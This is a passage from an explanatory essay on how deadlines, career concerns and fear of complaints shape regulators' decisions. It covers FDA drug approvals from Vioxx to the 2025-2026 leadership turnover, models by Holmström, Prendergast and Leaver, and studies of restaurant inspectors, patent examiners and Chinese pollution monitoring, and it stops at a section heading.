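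Cohen and colleagues estimate that hurried reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year in the United States and Europe. They count the extra death reports as deaths that more careful review would have prevented, although a report shows only that someone suspected the drug. They also accept that the public may not have lost overall. If regulators are too strict for the rest of the year, a looser December standard could be closer to the right one. Even so, the calendar is a poor way to decide which drugs get a looser standard.

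### What faster review was worth

Olson and a group led by the economist Tomas Philipson reached seemingly conflicting conclusions about the user-fee law because they measured different things. In a series of papers, Olson found that drugs with faster reviews had more reported adverse reactions. According to Viscusi and Zeckhauser's summary of her data on 381 drugs approved between 1990 and 2004, the average drug had 308 such reports in its first two years, including 56 deaths, and drugs that had spent longer under FDA review had fewer reports. But Chorniy and colleagues cite Grabowski and Wang, who found no relationship between review speed and adverse effects, and Berndt and co-authors, who found that the law had no effect on the rate of withdrawals.

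Philipson and co-authors (2008) estimated from sales data that earlier access was worth $7 billion to $20 billion to patients and $7 billion to $11 billion to companies, for a total of $14 billion to $31 billion. They translated this into 140,000 to 310,000 extra years of life. To estimate the harm, they attributed to the law all the damage done by drugs that companies submitted under it and later withdrew for safety reasons, which came to at most 56,000 years of life lost.

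Olson and Philipson could both be right. Suppose a quicker review causes ten more injuries from a drug but gets it to a thousand patients a year sooner. Olson's measure would record the injuries, while Philipson's would record a large gain. It is still unclear how much harm came from drugs that stayed on the market. Philipson's upper limit on harm counts only withdrawn drugs, but most of the reactions in a study like Olson's come from drugs that nobody withdrew. Philipson also estimates benefits from what people paid, which has the same weakness as Peltzman's method, because a drug can sell well for years without working. But his estimate could also understate the benefits, because it leaves out any new drugs that companies developed because approval had become quicker. Chorniy and colleagues found about one fewer drug in development for every three months of extra review time in a disease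 category.

On these numbers, patients probably benefited overall in the law's first decade. If so, the FDA had been too slow before 1992, as its critics said, and pressure against delay moved it closer to what the public wanted. Even then, more pressure would not necessarily help again.

### After Vioxx

On 30 September 2004 the drug company Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx after a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attack and stroke. The FDA had approved the drug in 1999, and about 20 million Americans had taken it. That November, David Graham, an FDA safety officer, told a Senate committee that the agency had failed the public and could not prevent another such disaster. He and his colleagues estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease, so this mistaken approval had more victims than any earlier American drug scandal.

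The FDA responded most clearly through warnings. It told makers of prescription anti-inflammatory painkillers to add boxed warnings about heart risks, and had Pfizer take a related drug, Bextra, off the market. Between 2004 and 2006 it required 1,569 changes to drug labels, including 77 new boxed warnings, according to Viscusi and Zeckhauser. In 2007 Congress gave it the power to order label changes and further studies for drugs already on sale. Until then, it had mostly had to negotiate these with companies. The next year the agency became less strict about meeting the user-fee deadlines.

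Approval numbers are harder to interpret. The FDA's drug centre approved 17 new drugs in 2002, 21 in 2003, 36 in 2004, 20 in 2005, 22 in 2006 and 18 in 2007. The fall after 2004 is weak evidence that the scandal made the agency more cautious, because 2004 was unusually high and approvals then returned to about their earlier level. The number also depends on what companies submit.

Even the warnings do not prove that officials were protecting themselves, because doctors had learned from Vioxx about real risks in a whole family of painkillers. New warnings on unrelated drugs, with no new evidence of risk, would be better evidence that officials feared blame, but the totals combine warnings on both groups of drugs.

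### Aduhelm and the pressure to approve

In March 2019 Biogen stopped two large trials of Aduhelm, its treatment for Alzheimer's disease, because they seemed likely to fail. It later reanalysed the data and found that a high dose had slowed patients' decline in one trial but not in the other. In November 2020 the FDA asked 11 outside advisers whether the positive trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten said no and one was uncertain. The agency's own statisticians also opposed approval, but the FDA approved the drug in June 2021.

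The FDA approved Aduhelm through accelerated approval, the route it had created during the AIDS epidemic, because the drug clears deposits of a protein called amyloid from the brain. But people disagreed about whether removing amyloid would help patients, and three of the agency's advisers resigned in protest.

An official who cared only about avoiding blame could have rejected the drug and pointed to the advisers' vote. But the company and many patients' advocates wanted it, and no new Alzheimer's medicine had reached the American market since 2003. The approval then led to an investigation, as Schmidt's staff would have predicted. In December 2022 two House committees published a report that criticized the agency's unusually close work with Biogen, including a joint briefing document for the advisers. Such close work looks like deference to the developer, though some officials may also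 have believed in the drug. Biogen discontinued the drug in 2024, after Medicare had declined to pay for it outside clinical trials.

### The FDA in 2025 and 2026

The FDA faced both kinds of pressure over Elevidys, Sarepta's gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Duchenne is a fatal muscle disease of boys, whose parents are among the best-organised patient advocates in the country. Peter Marks, who ran the FDA's centre for vaccines and gene therapies, overruled his reviewers to approve Elevidys in 2023. He overruled them again in 2024 to widen its use, after the main trial had missed its goal.

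In 2025 two teenagers who could no longer walk died of liver failure after taking it. On 18 July, after news of a third death in a trial of a different Sarepta therapy, the FDA asked the company to stop all shipments. Sarepta refused at first and then agreed. Families and conservative commentators attacked the decision, and on 28 July the agency let shipments resume for boys who could still walk. Vinay Prasad, Marks's successor, left the next day and was back within two weeks. In November the FDA added a boxed warning and limited the treatment to patients who can walk. The two teenagers' deaths give that restriction a medical basis, but the speed of the two reversals in July is harder to explain by medical evidence alone.

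Meanwhile, in June 2025, the agency announced a new priority voucher, which offers a decision in one to two months instead of the usual ten to twelve. Senior officials choose which products receive one, for reasons that include making drugs in the United States and lowering their price. Some companies received theirs alongside pricing agreements with the White House. Newsday's *FDA turmoil* (2026), an opinion article, accuses the Trump administration of tying certain approvals to political considerations. The danger is that reviewers will defer to their political superiors, because a reviewer who finds a problem in week five has to disappoint the officials who picked the drug.

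Political pressure could also work against approval. In February 2026 the FDA declined to review Moderna's flu vaccine, which used mRNA, a technology that several of the administration's health officials distrusted. About a week later, after a public outcry, it agreed to accept the application.

The agency was short of staff while all this happened. In March 2025 the health department announced that it would cut 3,500 FDA jobs, though it promised to spare reviewers and inspectors. Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* that more than a thousand posts were vacant in November 2026. Short staffing can delay decisions if reviewers let the deadline slip, or lead to careless approvals if they don't. The number of new drugs approved held up, at least in 2025.

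The leadership has also turned over quickly. Marty Makary resigned as commissioner in May 2026. His acting successor, Kyle Diamantas, resigned effective 4 December, and Sara Brenner is taking over (Bascom and Cooper, 2026, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*). The White House had already withdrawn its nominee for the permanent job, Heidi Overton (Gardner, 2026, *White House pulls nomination for FDA nominee Overton*). Analysts expected the withdrawal to cause little disruption. But officials who stay only months will probably have left before a bad approval shows its effects, while a delay annoys companies and the White House right away. Richard Pazdur, formerly the FDA's top cancer official, said the agency was at a critical juncture (Vinluan, 2026, *Former FDA Officials*). It is too early to know whether the drugs it approved in these two years are less safe.

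### How closely the errors follow the pressure

The best-supported finding is that the timing of approvals follows the deadline. Even the FDA accepts this, and the peak in approvals moved when the deadline changed. Carpenter's evidence on patient groups and media coverage is good but less secure, because pressure and medical need tend to rise together. The claim that deadlines produce more false approvals has weaker support still. The model predicts this only if reviewers have some extra reason to prefer approval, and analysts drew different conclusions from the safety data. Cohen and colleagues' results make the claim more believable but don't settle it. Vioxx, Aduhelm and Elevidys are single cases in which new evidence, sincere belief and outside pressure occurred together.

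Together, these findings support a modified version of Schmidt's complaint. Caution was a reasonable response to the pressure he described in 1974. When patients, deadlines and later the White House began to punish delay, the agency moved towards approval, and after Vioxx it moved partway back towards caution. So whether reviewers err towards caution or approval seems to depend on who is complaining and how soon, and overcaution is not a fixed trait of safety inspectors.

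## How career concerns and the fear of complaints shape an official's effort and verdicts

Deadlines and scandals put pressure on a whole agency, but individual officials read the files and recommend what to do. Most earn the same salary whether a decision turns out well or badly. Their next promotion or job, though, depends on how able other people think they are. Economists call officials' interest in that opinion "career concerns." Career concerns affect how hard officials work on a file and, when outsiders see only some of their mistakes, can also affect what they decide.

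### How reputation motivates effort

The economist Bengt Holmström set out the standard model in *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999), which first appeared in 1982. In the model, the result of a piece of work has three parts:

result = ability + effort + noise

Noise means everything else that affects the result, including luck. Everyone can see the result, but only the official knows her effort, and at the start nobody, including the official, knows her ability. Her current wage is fixed, and her next wage equals employers' estimate of her ability after they see the result, so she works hard now only to raise that estimate.

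Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999) solve a two-period version in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part I*. Suppose that ability has an average of 5 and a variance, or spread, of 1, and that luck also has a variance of 1. Effort of e costs the official e²/2, and she values her next wage as much as her present one. Because ability and luck vary equally, employers raise their estimate of her ability by half a unit when her result is one unit better than they expected. An extra unit of effort therefore adds 0.5 to her next wage. A small increase in effort costs her e per unit, so she works until e = 0.5.

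Employers know that she will do this. They expect a result of 5.5 and subtract 0.5 from the result they see, so on average her effort doesn't improve her reputation. She still makes the effort because employers would mistake slacking for a lack of ability. If she made no effort and had average ability and luck, the result would be 5 and employers would put her ability at 4.75. She would lose 0.25 in wages to avoid effort that bothers her only as much as losing 0.125 in wages.

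The general rule, if she does not discount the future, is

effort = variance of ability / (variance of ability + variance of noise)

With a noise variance of 9, employers credit only a tenth of any surprise to ability, and the official's effort falls to 0.1. The best level for the employer would be 1, since each unit of effort adds one unit to the result. Even the official with fairly clear results makes only half that effort.

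Outcomes are often a poor guide to how carefully a safety official worked. A careless review usually does no harm, because most products would have been sound anyway, and a disaster can still follow a careful one. The cancers caused by the drug DES appeared too late to affect the promotion of anyone who had approved it. The model predicts that officials in this position will check too little, but it does not predict that they will favour either approval or refusal.

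An official's effort also falls as her reputation settles. Employers learn something about her ability from each result, so the next result changes their opinion less. If both variances start at 1 and she thinks only about her next wage, her effort falls from 1/2 before the first result to 1/3 after it, 1/4 after two results and 1/11 after nine. Just before retirement, when no later wage depends on her work, it falls to zero. The model leaves out conscience and professional pride, so zero means no more effort than she would make for those reasons. Some of the incentive survives if ability changes over time, because employers then have to keep learning. Holmström's own model covers many periods, and *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”* (Heinsalu, 2018) corrects some of its mathematics without changing the character of the results.

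Dewatripont and colleagues think career concerns are particularly strong in government, where bonuses and other formal rewards tend to be crude. In Holmström's model, publishing more information about officials' work makes them try harder because it reduces noise. Dewatripont and colleagues show that better information can also weaken effort. For example, a student who expects to land near the pass mark may work harder if the university reports only a pass or a fail, because a small improvement could then change how employers see her. The FDA's review deadlines are also either met or missed, which may help explain why so many approvals come in the deadline month. An extra measure has no effect on effort if it adds nothing to what employers know about ability, or if the official cannot influence it beyond what employers already see.

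### Agencies with several vague goals

Drug reviewers are supposed to keep harmful drugs off the market, approve useful ones and decide on time. In *The economics of career concerns, part II* (1999), Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole argue that officials have weaker incentives when their agency has several missions than when it has one.

Extending the worked example shows one way this can happen. Suppose the official has two tasks, each with its own noise, that the same ability helps with both, and that how burdensome the work is depends on her total effort. Employers have two clues to her ability, so they rely less on each. A surprise of one unit in either task moves their estimate by a third of a unit instead of a half. Her total effort across both tasks falls from 0.5 to 0.33, and with four tasks it would fall to 0.2.

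The loss is greater when the missions are "fuzzy", so that outsiders are unsure which goals the agency is pursuing. If a reviewer clears her files quickly, employers cannot tell whether she is good at the job or has put speed ahead of care, so she has less reason to work hard. Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole conclude that agencies with several missions get less autonomy, and that officials work harder when they specialize. On this reasoning, a legislature that also told a safety regulator to promote innovation could weaken the regulator's checking, even if nobody pressed it to approve anything.

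Holmström noted that career motives can do harm as well as good, depending on how closely what builds a person's reputation matches what the employer needs. For officials, the two can differ when outsiders hear about one kind of mistake but not the other.

### When superiors learn of mistakes from complaints

Superiors inside an agency, like the legislators who oversee it, mostly wait for complaints. *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* (Prendergast, 2003) analyzes how this affects an official who decides whether people get something they want, such as a visa, a medical procedure or release without arrest.

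In his model, half of the applicants should get the benefit. The official looks into each case and reaches a view that is usually right. The applicant knows whether he should get the benefit but wants it either way, so he complains if she wrongly refuses him and keeps quiet if she wrongly approves him. He does not contest a correct refusal, because complaining takes some effort and an investigation would only confirm the decision. The superior chooses how often to investigate each kind of case and penalizes the official when an investigation proves her wrong.

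Suppose the official is right 70 per cent of the time and thinks an applicant should be refused. If she refuses him, there is a 30 per cent chance that she is wrong, in which case he would complain and a superior who looked into every complaint would catch her. If she approves him, there is a 70 per cent chance that she is wrong, but nobody will complain, so the superior can catch her only through spot checks. If the superior checks 30 per cent of approvals, her chance of getting caught is 0.7 × 0.3, or 21 per cent, so she is safer approving a request that she believes she should refuse.

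A sensible superior would choose the 30 per cent if he ignored the effect on her honesty. In Prendergast's main example, the cost of checking rises with the square of how often the superior checks. If he weighed that cost only against the mistakes he would correct, he would investigate every complaint and check approvals at a rate equal to the share that are wrong. At those rates, any official who is ever wrong does better by giving in.

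To get honest refusals, the superior has to make complaints less threatening and undeserved approvals riskier. With these numbers, his best policy is to ignore about 11 per cent of valid complaints and check 38 per cent of approvals. In 1,000 cases he would carry out about 323 investigations instead of 300 but correct 190 mistakes instead of 195. The less accurate his officials are, the more valid complaints he has to ignore, because less accurate officials fear complaints more. He might also make officials wait longer before deciding, since an official who is surer of her decision has less to fear from refusing. Unanswered complaints, seemingly pointless audits and long delays may therefore be necessary to get officials to refuse when they should.

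The problem arises when what the applicant wants differs from what the public needs. In *Consumers and Agency Problems*, Prendergast (2002) finds that feedback improves decisions when the people giving it want what the superior wants, but can leave the public worse off when they don't. An agency could avoid this problem by letting people decide their own cases, but it usually exists because they would decide badly from the public's point of view, as suspects would if they could choose whether to be arrested.

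Prendergast's evidence comes from the Los Angeles police. The department had long been reluctant to act on complaints, but in 1998 it began to investigate all of them more seriously and to suspend or fire officers it found at fault. Complaints rose sharply, and over the next few years the department suspended or fired more than 10 per cent of its officers, compared with less than 0.05 per cent per year before the change. By 2001 narcotics arrests had fallen by about half, and officers had become less willing to confront suspects.

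The model predicts this fall in arrests because suspects can complain about an arrest, but hardly anyone complains about a drug deal that the police ignored. But the evidence comes from one department over a few turbulent years, which included a major corruption scandal. Some of the arrests that officers stopped making may also have been unjustified, in which case the complaints were working as intended.

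In the model, only one party can complain. But a burglary victim can protest if the police let the burglar go, and an officer who expects complaints from both sides cannot avoid them by favoring one. Prendergast thinks his argument fits best where the people harmed by a wrongful approval do not know about it or are too poorly organized to object.

For medicines, who can complain depends on how the drug fails. Patients who take a useless drug seldom find out, so the company is often the only party that knows enough to complain. Patients injured by a dangerous drug are more likely to learn what happened, and their cases led to the hearings Schmidt described. A reviewer who wanted to avoid complaints would therefore be more lenient about weak evidence of benefit than about signs of danger.

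### Leaver's model of complaint avoidance

Prendergast assumes that an official wants to avoid an investigation that could prove her wrong. In *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, Leaver (2007) traces the fear of complaints to the official's wish to look capable, and shows that this fear affects weaker officials most. The phrase "minimal squawk" comes from George Hilton, who suggested in 1972 that regulators keep companies happy in the hope of getting a job with them. Leaver's regulators want to make good decisions, but they also care what their professional peers and future employers outside the industry think of them.

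In a simple example, a commissioner regulates an electricity company's prices. The company's costs are equally likely to be low or high, and only the company knows which. The commissioner should be tough and open a review to cut prices if costs are low, but be generous and leave prices alone if they are high. She makes her own estimate of the costs, which is right 90 per cent of the time if she is able and 60 per cent if she is weaker. She knows which kind she is, but employers initially think the two kinds are equally likely.

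The company first makes it known that it will publicize any tough decision that turns out to be wrong and keep quiet about generous ones. The commissioner then makes her estimate and her decision. The company protests or stays silent, and employers revise their opinion of her.

Suppose employers believe that every commissioner follows her own estimate. After a tough decision that proves right, they put the chance that she is able at 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 60 per cent. After one that proves wrong, they put it at 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4), or 20 per cent. They learn nothing from a generous decision, so they stay at 50 per cent. An able commissioner who is tough can therefore expect a rating of 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 20, or 56 per cent, which is higher than the 50 per cent she would get by being generous. A weaker one can expect only 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 20, or 44 per cent, so she would look better by being generous,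 even when she thinks costs are low.

Giving in would raise her reputation by 6 points but cut her chance of making the right decision from 60 to 40 per cent. With these numbers, she gives in only if going from the worst possible reputation to a perfect one is worth more to her than about 3.3 times the satisfaction of one right decision.

Even then, a weaker commissioner does not give in every time. If weaker commissioners were never tough, employers would take any tough decision as proof of ability, so weaker commissioners would want to be tough. In equilibrium, they give in just often enough to make the two choices equally attractive. In this example, a weaker commissioner who thinks costs are low is still tough at least 87 per cent of the time, however much she cares about her reputation. If abler commissioners were right 99 per cent of the time and weaker ones 51 per cent, the minimum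 would be about 57 per cent. The wish to avoid complaints can therefore bias officials' decisions without making them give in to every threat.

### The test on American utility commissions

Many American states regulate electricity prices through a commission whose members serve fixed terms. A formal price review is a public, court-like proceeding in which the company must produce a year of cost data, both sides file testimony, and a judge recommends a decision. Everyone can then see whether the commission was right to open the case, whereas a decision to leave prices alone attracts little notice. The economist Paul Joskow predicted in 1974 that almost no reviews would take place while costs were falling, because companies would have no reason to ask for them and commissions would want to avoid conflict.

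To test her model, Leaver used the length of commissioners' terms as a proxy for how much they cared about their outside reputation. A commissioner with a short term will soon be looking for her next job and has less time in office to enjoy having made a good decision. By Leaver's formula, with a discount rate of 5 per cent, reputation matters about twice as much to a commissioner with a five-year term as to one with a ten-year term. If commissioners are trying to avoid complaints, shorter terms should lead to fewer reviews, especially when costs are falling and a price cut is due. Leaver compared this with a version of capture in which companies bribe regulators. That version predicts more reviews under shorter terms, because bribery is harder when the two sides have less time to build trust.

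Her data cover 99 electric companies in 39 states from 1982 to 1990. Five states changed the length of their commissioners' terms during those years, and in four of them the terms ended up shorter. Pennsylvania made the biggest change, from ten years to five. Leaver first compared those five states with 24 that kept terms of six years or more:

| States | Companies facing a new review, 1982 | Companies facing a new review, 1990 | Change in percentage points |
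|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their terms (average fell from 6.6 to 4.8 years) | 63.6% | 4.6% | −59.0 |
| Kept long terms | 57.1% | 24.5% | −32.6 |

Reviews became rarer everywhere, but they fell by 26.4 points more in the states that changed their terms (standard error 14.6). This result is significant at the 10 per cent level but not at the usual 5 per cent, and the true difference could plausibly lie anywhere from slightly below zero to about 55 points. These figures come from the 2007 working paper. Leaver's final article, published in 2009, reached the same conclusion about the two theories.

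She then looked at 11 states before and after each one shortened its terms, starting with Massachusetts in 1976. The share of companies under review fell by about 20 percentage points at the change and was roughly flat before and after it.

Regressions that controlled for the companies' finances, other features of the commissions and state politics gave a smaller but more precise estimate. Moving from a five-year to a six-year term raised the chance of a review in a given year by 6.3 percentage points on average. The increase was 12.4 points for companies whose costs had fallen most and zero for those whose costs had risen most. This pattern is better evidence for complaint avoidance than the average effect, because a general difference between active and passive commissions would not produce it. However, the pattern lost statistical significance when Leaver compared each company only with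 itself over time, without allowing for the effect of earlier reviews.

The data do not consistently show whether the company or the commission asked for a review, and companies usually ask for one when they want to charge more. If longer terms had only encouraged companies to ask for increases, customers in those states should have paid more. Instead, they paid about 0.067 cents less per kilowatt-hour for each extra year of term. Leaver puts the saving at about $20 a year for an average household, but her calculation assumes that a household used about 31,000 kilowatt-hours a year, roughly three times what American homes used. A saving of $6 or $7 is more realistic.

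The main rival explanation is that commissioners learn on the job. Shorter terms bring in more new commissioners, who may hold fewer reviews because they do not yet know how to run one, and practice may make each review easier than the last. Leaver used the number of companies a commission had reviewed in the previous year as a rough measure of experience. Controlling for it reduced the average effect of term length but strengthened the effect when costs were falling. She also notes that reviews dropped as soon as states shortened their terms, when sitting commissioners were as experienced as before but would need another job sooner. Both findings support her explanation, but neither is conclusive. A better test, which she left to later research, would follow individual commissioners and compare those with equal experience but different amounts of time left in office.

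*Squawking & Capture*, an essay from the Cicero Institute, a policy organization, accepts that the evidence counts against bribery but not against capture in a broader sense. Large companies can afford more lawyers and publicity, so their complaints are the most threatening. If commissioners avoided reviewing large companies for that reason, it would be hard to tell complaint avoidance from capture. Leaver did not test whether term length mattered more for large companies than for small ones. The essay also considers what happens if the regulated company is itself the employer a commissioner wants to impress. How much this matters depends on how often officials later take jobs in the industry.

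Governments often introduce short terms to stop regulators getting too close to companies, as Italy did for the head of its central bank after a scandal in 2005. But if Leaver is right, short terms can make regulators softer. She does not recommend jobs for life, because bribery might become a problem if terms were much longer than those in her data.

### Who can complain, to whom and how soon

The electricity company in Leaver's model publicizes only the mistakes that hurt it. A critic with the opposite interest would push officials the other way. Applied to the approval of products, her model predicts:

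| Mistakes that outsiders hear about | Lean of the less able officials |
|---|---|
| Only false refusals | Toward approval |
| Only false approvals | Toward refusal |
| Both | None |
| Neither | None |

Complaints are thus one source of the unequal blame weights that shift an official's threshold. Schmidt was describing an agency in the second row. Publicizing both kinds of mistake, or neither, should remove the bias, but the two policies would affect effort differently. In Holmström's model, an official whose results never become public has no career reason to check anything. Leaver recommends independent public audits, which would report good decisions as well as bad ones, and support for groups whose interests oppose the industry's.

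Officials in the same agency may also answer to different people, so Schmidt's complaint about Congress and his reviewers' complaint about their managers could both be true. A commissioner who answers to Congress would lean toward refusal, and a reviewer whose managers hear mainly from companies would lean toward approval. Miller's insulin story does not fit this pattern, because the more senior official was the less cautious one.

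Officials change jobs, so a reviewer may escape blame for harm that appears late. Suppose a company protests against a refusal at once, but the harm from a bad approval takes five years to appear. If there is an even chance that the blame will still reach the reviewer, and she discounts the future at 10 per cent a year, she would give a scandal only about three-tenths of its full weight when she makes the decision. It would have to damage her career more than three times as much as the company's complaint for her to fear the two equally. If the harm were likely to appear within weeks, a much smaller scandal would make her cautious.

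## Evidence on inspectors: workload, promotion and jobs in industry

Leaver had to infer what commissioners wanted from the length of their terms. Other researchers have followed individual officials through thousands of decisions about restaurants, patents and accounting fraud. Few of these officials could cause a disaster on the scale of thalidomide, but their records show how time pressure, promotion rules and the prospect of a private job affect what they look for and report.

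### How much inspectors differ

An inspection report lists only the violations that the inspector found, which may be far fewer than actually exist. Suppose two nuclear plants each break ten rules. If one plant's inspector notices eight of the violations and the other's notices four, the second plant will look twice as safe. Jin and Lee, who studied restaurant inspections in Florida, point out that an agency has to worry about its own inspectors' diligence as well as the firms' compliance.

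The economist Jonathan Feinstein addressed this problem in a 1989 study of American nuclear plants by estimating how often plants broke rules separately from how often inspectors noticed. He assumed that an inspector's habits affect only detection, which would be wrong if managers let standards slip when they expected a lax inspector. Ibanez and Toffel (2017), in *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment*, cite his work as evidence that inspectors are fallible and differ from one another.

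Ibanez and Toffel summarize three studies, including Macher, Mayo and Nickerson's (2011) study of FDA drug factory inspections, as linking the number of violations inspectors report to their tenure, training and gender, and to whether they have visited the site before. Such comparisons do not fully explain the differences, because an agency may send its most experienced inspectors to its worst factories. But inspectors in one agency work under the same laws and answer to the same legislature, so if they differ widely in what they report, unequal blame for errors cannot be the whole explanation of how strict an inspector is.

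### Restaurant inspectors late in the day

Ibanez and Toffel got around the problem of who visits which site by comparing each inspector's visits to the same restaurant or other food business on different occasions. They used 12,017 food-safety inspections by 86 inspectors in Alaska, Lake County in Illinois and Camden County in New Jersey, between 2007 and 2015. The average visit produced about 2.4 citations. That number changed with things that had nothing to do with the kitchen:

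| Circumstance | Change in citations |
|---|---|
| Each earlier inspection that day | −3.2% |
| Visit likely to run past the inspector's usual finishing time | −5.1% |
| Each violation cited at the inspector's previous stop | +1.5% |
| Previous stop had clearly got worse since its last inspection | +8% |
| Previous stop had clearly improved | No clear effect |

An inspector would cite about 12 per cent fewer violations on the fifth visit of the day than on the first. Inspectors returning to a place cited 11 per cent fewer violations than inspectors new to it.

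The restaurants' earlier records had almost no relation to their place in the day's schedule, so inspectors don't seem to have saved the cleanest kitchens for the afternoon. If anything, dirtier places tended to come slightly later. Inspectors also told Ibanez and Toffel that kitchens often get dirtier as the day goes on and more customers arrive. Together, these points are fairly good evidence that the schedule itself changed what inspectors reported, although nobody assigned the schedules at random.

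Ibanez and Toffel assume that inspectors miss violations but never invent them, because every citation needs evidence. On that assumption, inspectors who have just left a filthy kitchen write more citations at the next one because they are more alert. But if the bad visit also makes them more willing to cite borderline conditions, some of the extra citations are mistakes that count against the restaurant.

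Their estimate of the harm is much less secure. They calculate that removing the two end-of-day effects across the United States would produce about 109,000 more citations a year, a rise of 4.5 per cent, and prevent about 23,000 hospital admissions for food poisoning. The admissions figure relies on a ratio from research in Los Angeles, where a 5 per cent improvement in hygiene scores went with a 20 per cent fall in admissions. But the better scores in Los Angeles reflected cleaner kitchens, and citing more violations does not in itself make a kitchen cleaner. The published version, *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* (Ibanez and Toffel, 2020), includes a safer calculation that inspectors would detect 11 per cent more violations if agencies removed the end-of-day effects and doubled the extra alertness that follows a bad visit.

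Fatigue can make some officials stricter. Danziger and colleagues, whose 2011 study Ibanez and Toffel discuss, found that eight judges became more likely to refuse parole as they made more rulings in a day. Critics have questioned whether the order of those cases was random, but the contrast with inspectors makes sense, because officials who run short of energy or time probably fall back on whatever happens by default. A restaurant stays open with its violations unrecorded if the inspector stops looking, whereas a prisoner stays in prison if the judge avoids a hard decision.

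### Patent examiners who get less time

An examiner at the US Patent and Trademark Office decides whether an invention is new and not obvious. The law presumes that it is, so an examiner who cannot explain in writing why an application fails must grant it. A false approval creates an invalid patent, which lets its owner charge monopoly prices for something that should be free to copy, or demand fees from people who use it.

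Patent examiners get less time for each application as they rise through the federal pay grades. Frakes and Wasserman, in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, used these reductions to test whether time pressure leads to more grants. They collected 1.4 million applications that about 9,000 examiners had decided by July 2012, and followed the same examiners from one grade to the next. The patent office granted 68 per cent of these applications.

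| Pay grade | Hours per application: artificial intelligence | Hours per application: compound tools | Rise in grant rate since GS-7 (percentage points) | Rise after allowing for years of experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | 19.7 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | 17.3 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | 15.3 | 7.7 | 3.3 |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | 13.8 | 11.5 | 4.9 |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | 12.0 | 14.8 | 6.6 |
| GS-13, may sign some decisions alone | 25.3 | 11.0 | 16.8 | 8.4 |
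| GS-14 | 23.4 | 10.2 | 18.6 | 10.3 |

An examiner who reaches the top of this scale has about half as much time as a beginner and grants 10 to 19 percentage points more applications. Promotion also brings experience, more money and, at the last two steps, less supervision, but these do not fully explain the rise. The grant rate jumps at each promotion and then tends to fall while the examiner stays in the same grade. By the ninth year at GS-14, it is more than 5 percentage points below its level on arrival. Growing experience would not produce such jumps. Money would not either, since pay rises within a grade do not lead to more grants. Less supervision cannot explain the increases at lower promotions, where supervision stays the same.

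Other signs also suggest that examiners check less thoroughly after promotion. They search less for earlier inventions and make fewer rejections for obviousness, which take the most time to write. The European and Japanese offices, which apply similar rules but spend more on each application, are also less likely to approve the patents these examiners grant. This is strong evidence that lack of time causes false approvals in this office. The evidence is weakest for the lower grades, where most examiners are promoted so fast that Frakes and Wasserman could estimate the separate effect of experience only from those promoted more slowly.

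According to Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review recent work, Frakes and Wasserman later found that hurried examiners are more likely to allow an invalid patent than to reject a valid one. They estimated that giving examiners more time would cost $660 million a year and save more than $900 million on litigation and the application process.

The fall in grant rates between promotions also fits poorly with the simplest career-concerns model, in which officials put in less effort as their reputations become established. Rejecting an application takes more work than approving it, yet examiners who stay in a grade for years reject more. Frakes and Wasserman suggest that examiners gradually learn to develop better grounds for rejection, until the next promotion leaves them too little time to use them.

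Since 1962, drugs have needed the FDA's approval to reach the market, so the same shortage of staff should delay them instead, at least when no deadline is close.

### Chinese officials and the water monitors

At the patent office, promotion affected decisions because it reduced the time available, but in China the hope of promotion itself changed how strictly local officials treated polluters. During the 1990s the central government built several hundred stations to measure water quality in the main rivers. It chose the sites largely for hydrological reasons, such as the depth and speed of the water, and used the readings mostly for science. In 2003 it began setting targets for the readings and counting them when deciding which local leaders to promote.

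A monitoring station can detect only pollution that enters the river upstream of it. *Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China* (He, Wang and Zhang) therefore compares factories just upstream and just downstream of stations, using data from 2000 to 2007. A tonne of waste did roughly the same harm from either group, but only waste from the upstream factories could count against a local leader.

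Polluting factories just upstream discharged at least 57 per cent less organic pollution than those just downstream. They were also at least 24 per cent less productive, making less from the same labour and equipment. Local governments had threatened to shut the upstream factories down unless they spent heavily on cleaning up, and that spending did not raise output.

Other comparisons also support the explanation that officials were thinking of their careers. The productivity gap appeared only after 2003 and was absent from industries that pollute little. It came mainly from cities whose leaders could still be promoted, and there was no significant gap in cities whose leaders could not. Upstream factories paid more in pollution fees although they emitted less. The gap was also larger at automated stations, which suggests to He and colleagues that officials had been tampering with the readings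 at manual ones.

This design identifies a cause more convincingly than most work on regulators, because the stations were already in place when the promotion rules changed. It also comes closer than any of the drug studies to directly testing the blame model. A tonne of waste did the same harm on either side of a station, but officials took more of the blame for waste released upstream. The same officials were strict upstream and lax downstream, so it would make little sense to call them either overcautious or captured by industry. However, the study covers political leaders who could order a factory to close, and it has no data on what individual inspectors saw or wrote down.

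The readings still had some value as a target. Total industrial emissions of the measured pollutant fell after 2003, and the average reading improved by more than half a grade on a six-grade scale by 2007. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) found that new automatic stations cut wastewater emissions in upstream counties by 22 per cent and reduced deaths from digestive disease. But factories adapt to monitoring too. VoxChina's *Pollution in the Rain* describes reports of plants releasing waste when it rains.

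### Two predictions about jobs in industry

Officials may later work for companies they now regulate, or for law firms that represent such companies. *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) sets out two opposite predictions about how this affects officials' work. Under the "rent seeking" hypothesis, officials are lenient with firms that might hire them. Under the "human capital" hypothesis, they enforce the rules aggressively to build and display expertise that private employers will pay for.

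Sheila Bair, a former head of the agency that insures American bank deposits, feared that regulators would be lenient with institutions that might later hire them. PBS quotes her call for a lifetime ban on regulators working for financial institutions they have regulated. Such leniency would be hard to police. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023) point out in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* that a bribe requires an explicit agreement, which a whistleblower can expose, but an official who hopes for a job only has to notice whom the industry has hired in the past.

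### Patent examiners and the firms that hire them

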